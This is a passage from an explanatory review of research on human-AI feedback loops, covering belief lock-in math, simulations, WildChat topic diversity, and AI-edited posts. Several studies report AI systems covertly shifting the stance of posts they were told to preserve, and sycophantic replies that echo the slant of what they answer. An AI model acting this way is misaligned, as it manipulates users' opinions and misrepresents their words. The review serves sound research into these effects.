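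νᵢ = (pᵢ × mᵢ + w × qⱼ × νⱼ) / (pᵢ + w × qⱼ)

qᵢ = pᵢ + w × qⱼ

- i is the agent who is updating, and j is the agent i listens to.
- mᵢ is i's private estimate, the average of all the measurements i has taken.
- pᵢ is the precision of that private estimate, meaning 1 divided by its variance. It grows by the same amount with each measurement.
- νᵢ is i's combined belief, and qᵢ is how precise i thinks it is.
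- νⱼ and qⱼ are j's combined belief and its precision from the round before.
- w is i's trust in j. At 0, i ignores j. At 1, i takes j's stated precision at face value, and above 1, i gives j even more credit than that.

An agent who listens to several others adds up their contributions. In the paper's main case, people talk only to the AI. The AI trusts each person by an amount λ₁, and each person trusts the AI by λ₂. With N agents in total, the group settles on a false belief if

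(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left side is the factor by which confidence grows each time a belief passes from people to the AI and back. When it is above 1, repetition multiplies confidence on every trip, while real evidence only adds to it. New measurements soon have almost no effect, and the belief stays near whatever the early ones suggested. With 100 people and one AI, any trust above 0.1 on both sides is enough to cause this.

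The rule goes wrong because each person treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, even though the answer is partly based on that person's own belief.

### Ten people estimate a crowd

Suppose ten people each estimate the size of a march that 50,000 people attended. Each estimate has a standard deviation of 10,000, and the ten average 54,000, an ordinary error for a group this small. Call the precision of one person's estimate 1.

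A model averages the ten estimates and adds up their precisions, each of which is 1, to get 10. Each person adds this 10 to their own 1 and gets 11, although their own estimate was already among the ten. In the next round, the model adds up the ten 11s to get 110, and each person adds that to their original 1 to get 111, even though nobody has counted the marchers again.

More careful people remember that the model's answer already includes their own estimate. They count only the other nine estimates in the first round and add nothing in later rounds, because the model's later answers contain no new evidence. The table shows 95 percent ranges for someone whose own estimate was 54,000.

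| Round | Precision, double counting | Range | Precision, discounting | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 34,400–73,600 | 1 | 34,400–73,600 |
| 1 | 11 | 48,100–59,900 | 10 | 47,800–60,200 |
| 2 | 111 | 52,100–55,900 | 10 | 47,800–60,200 |
| 3 | 1,111 | 53,400–54,600 | 10 | 47,800–60,200 |

The first round helps both groups because everyone hears from nine other people. By the second round, those who double count have ruled out the true figure.

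People in both groups end up agreeing, though. The careful people all settle on exactly 54,000, and the others come very close to it. Agreement alone is therefore not a sign of lock-in, since people who pool their evidence correctly also agree. The two groups differ in how sure they are and in whether a new count could still change their minds.

The result also depends on how confident the model sounds. If it reported the average precision of the ten people instead of the sum, each person's total would be 2, 3 and 4 after the first, second and third rounds, still less than the evidence justifies. In the paper's terms, λ₁ would be one tenth and the left side of the condition would be exactly 1. At that value, the group still approaches the truth if new measurements keep coming, but Qiu and colleagues found that the group becomes overconfident.

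In the proof, "false" means only that the group never reaches exactly the right number. If the AI pools early evidence from many people whose errors are independent, the frozen belief will usually be close to the truth. Lock-in does more damage when people start with the same mistake.

Real people may also rely on the model less than the rule assumes. In the example, people give the model 99.9 percent of the weight by the third round. In the experiment by Logg and colleagues, people moved only 34 percent of the way toward an average of 314 people's estimates. If people always gave most of the weight to what they had seen themselves, new evidence would eventually lead the whole group to the truth.

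Language models also count repeated information as new evidence. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models one report and then eight more that only repeated it. With ordinary training on the task, the models' answers drifted by about as much as a move from 50 to 73 percent confidence. Extra training on telling copies from new observations cut the drift by about 90 percent, and the models still responded to new information. But the prompts stated which reports were copies, which web pages rarely do.

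### A hundred simulated people

To see how the loop might work with opinions expressed in words, Qiu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano simulate 100 people and an authority that those people consulted. The authority took its views from the group's beliefs, but the simulated people thought it had expertise of its own. The four topics came from a Reddit debate forum, and one was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the late US Supreme Court justice, betrayed her ideals by not retiring earlier.

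Another model placed each belief on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the beliefs converged near one end, at around 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, they started in two groups with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds they were tightly clustered around 0.9.

The instructions probably pushed the group towards the extremes. They required each simulated person to state a belief in fewer than ten words and added "you must take a unambiguous stance", so someone who had come to think both sides had a point could not say so. The simulated people also never received new evidence, and they all ran on the same model as the authority, so they may have found its reasoning unusually convincing. The simulation shows that such a loop can produce convergence, but not how likely that is among real people.

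### Topics in WildChat conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over about a year on a website offering access to OpenAI's models. They removed conversations that looked automated, then used a language model to list the concepts in each remaining one. A program sorted about 5.4 million of these concepts into a hierarchy, from broad groups down to specific concepts. The main analysis covered the 2.5 percent of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

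Their measure of diversity takes pairs of concepts at random and finds the smallest branch that contains both:

diversity = 1 − log(average of tree size / branch size) / log(tree size)

The score is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are all the same. In a tree of a million concepts, it would be 0.5 if every pair shared a branch of 1,000 concepts.

The first of the two predictions the researchers tested was that diversity in users' messages would fall over time. On the moral and political concepts, it fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users.

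The second was that the trend would bend downwards when the website switched to a newer model version. To test this, they compared the slope of the trend just before and just after each switch, since gradual changes in the world shouldn't cause a sudden bend. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches. The last GPT-3.5 Turbo update gave mixed results on other measures.

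They also followed the most active 1 percent of users, which helps rule out changes in who was using the site as an explanation. Updates were associated with lower diversity on all six versions of the measure, but only two results were statistically significant and the main one fell just short (p = 0.07), so they describe the support as partial. They write that they "aren't yet certain why there are such drops".

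Several other explanations are possible:

- Different people may have come to the site, or people who found it unhelpful may have left.
- Users may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, or to a competitor.
- GPT-4 data is missing for about four months in the middle of the period, so conversations before and after the gap may differ for other reasons.
- A new version may answer differently and so prompt different follow-up questions, without changing what anyone believes.

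A bigger problem is that the measure counts the subjects users discuss, not the positions they take. A user who wants stricter gun laws and one who wants no gun laws would both be counted under "gun control". Measured diversity could therefore fall while opinions move apart, or stay level while users come to agree. The analysis also assumes that each update was trained on data from recent users, which the researchers could not check because they had no access to OpenAI's training data.

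### Edited posts and collective opinion

A chatbot can also affect opinion by changing what people say to each other. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to write or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, starting from people's own words. LinkedIn offered a similar feature for more than two years.

The models were instructed to preserve the posts' original meaning, but their edits shifted the posts' stance, for instance towards gun control and against atheism. Models from different companies mostly shifted posts in the same direction. When asked directly, the models gave a favorable view of atheism, so surveying their opinions would not have predicted the shift against it.

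The researchers then modelled what happens when people read each other's edited posts:

new opinion = k × original opinion + (1 − k) × average of friends' opinions after editing

Here k is stubbornness, the weight people keep on the view they started with. Suppose everyone is equally stubborn, friends influence each other equally, and each edit keeps a share r of the writer's opinion and replaces the rest with the AI's own position. The final shift in average opinion is then larger than the shift from a single round of editing by a factor of

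(1 − k) / (k + (1 − k) × (1 − r))

When k is 0.3 and r is 0.9, the factor is about 1.9, so if the AI's edits would move the average post by 3 points out of 100, opinion would end up 5.7 points from where it would otherwise have been. If k is 0.1 instead, the factor is 4.7.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, using edits by Google's Gemma 3. In the most extreme result, where 60 percent of users let the model edit their posts, the long-run shift was 8.9 times the one-off bias. The simulated users responded to an edited post exactly as if it were their friend's real opinion.

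This process differs from lock-in because the AI in the model never learns from its users, and people never forget their original opinions. If the editing stopped, opinions would drift back to where they would have been without it.

The same study shows how easily a platform can change the slant. It tested the instructions behind "Explain this post", a feature on X that uses Grok to add context to posts. On 78 posts about abortion, Grok backed up pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. The researchers traced this to one guideline, which told Grok to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". Without that line, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

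### Political comments after ChatGPT's release

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, found that discussion in r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, became less uniform after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. If chatbots were drawing everyone towards one view, it should have become more uniform.

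Researchers scored about 6.9 million posts and comments from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative), based on whether Democrats or Republicans in Congress used the same phrases more often in 2021. For example, "gun violence" counts as liberal and "illegal immigrants" as conservative.

A plain comparison of comments before and after the release would pick up any change that happens every winter. The researchers therefore compared September 2022 to February 2023 with the same months a year earlier:

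effect = (after − before, 2022–23) − (after − before, 2021–22)

In an invented example, liberal users' average score falls by 0.002 after November in the earlier year and by 0.005 after November in the ChatGPT year. The estimated effect is the extra fall of 0.003.

The real effect is about the same size. Liberal users' comments moved 0.003 further left, and conservative users' comments 0.003 further right. Scores are so close to zero that a shift of this size would put a typical comment among the most extreme 30 percent on its own side. Comments also became slightly less hostile and less toxic.

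The comparison assumes that nothing else made the second winter different, but the 2022 midterm elections took place three weeks before the release. The researchers repeated the analysis with false release dates, including election day, and found no similar polarization.

The researchers suspect sycophancy, because replies that looked AI-assisted moved towards the slant of whatever they answered. Most people reply to those on their own side, so this would push the two sides apart. The evidence is weak. They classed comments as AI-assisted if an AI detector rated them among the 30 percent least likely to be human. The detector gave the average comment only a 29 percent chance of being human, even though three-quarters of the study period came before ChatGPT existed.

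Wang and colleagues stress that they measured what people posted, not what they believed. The study covers only the first three months, which is probably too soon for a new model to have been trained on those comments. It is therefore evidence against quick convergence of opinion, but it can't rule out a slower feedback loop.

A second Reddit study shows how easily text can give a false impression of convergence. In August 2026, Fengming Liu reported that conservatives on one forum had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT's release. Liu withdrew the finding that November in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026), because the measure rated longer comments as more alike. The conservatives' comments had been getting shorter for years, and when they stopped shrinking, the conservatives seemed to be starting to write more alike.

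When Liu compared only comments of similar length, the shift fell from 0.96 standard deviations to 0.13, which could easily be chance. Liu also tried more than 2,000 other dates, and ChatGPT's release did not stand out. Left-wing and right-wing comments had already grown more alike between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The WildChat study compared short concepts instead of whole comments, so it doesn't have the problem with comment length, but trying many arbitrary dates would also be a good test of its results.

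### What would establish lock-in

None of this evidence follows a belief all the way round the loop. To establish lock-in, researchers would need to show several things together:

- The same people, surveyed repeatedly, move towards one position on a question, and don't merely talk about fewer subjects.
- They become more confident without learning anything new, and good opposing evidence moves them less than it used to.
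- Using the chatbot causes the change. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen users.
- The next model picks up the change from its users. A developer could test this by training two versions of a model, one of them without any data from people who had used the earlier model.
- The belief persists after the loop is broken.

AI companies are best placed to do this because they have the conversations and can randomly assign users different versions of a chatbot. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues found no clear build-up from covert persuasion, but it covered only the model's influence on people.

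### What works against the loop

New evidence is the most direct protection, but in the lock-in model it helps only while trust is below the threshold. Checking what the AI says lowers that trust. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, model errors that spread among people and then enter an AI's training. Without any filtering of AI content, their equations imply that errors die out if

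(1 − δ) × ((1 − μ) × α + μ) < 1

Here δ is the share of error that people remove by checking or forgetting, μ is the share of their information that comes from AI, and α is how much errors grow as people pass them on. If α is 1.2 and μ is 0.3, removing 10 percent of the error each round is too little to prevent a runaway loop, but 15 percent is enough. If people don't magnify errors when they share them (α of 1 or less), any checking is enough, so AI alone can't start a runaway loop in this model.

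Retraining too rarely and retraining too often both carry risks. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* warned that companies would retrain too rarely. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly describes a "trust trap", in which users come to trust an assistant because it matches them well, and it then holds them to preferences it learned long ago. But in the model that Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues present in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026), an AI can reliably improve what a population learns if it updates slowly, but not if it updates quickly on beliefs it has already shaped. Whether the new data contains anything the old model didn't help to write probably matters more than how often a developer retrains.

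Live search can bring in new evidence between training runs, making answers depend less on what earlier users believed. Search becomes less useful as more web pages repeat what chatbots have said, since a model may treat copies of the same claim as independent sources.

Competing models could keep several feedback loops separate. Acemoglu and colleagues find that separate systems, each trained on input from people who know about a given topic, improve learning even when they update quickly, and that replacing them with one general system makes learning worse on at least one topic. Today's leading chatbots are competing general systems rather than specialists, and they may not differ enough to help much. Hewitt and colleagues detected no overall difference between six models in how they changed users' views. How similar models are is still disputed, and *How Strong Is the Evidence for the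 Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reexamines a prominent claim that models from different companies are converging on the same answers.
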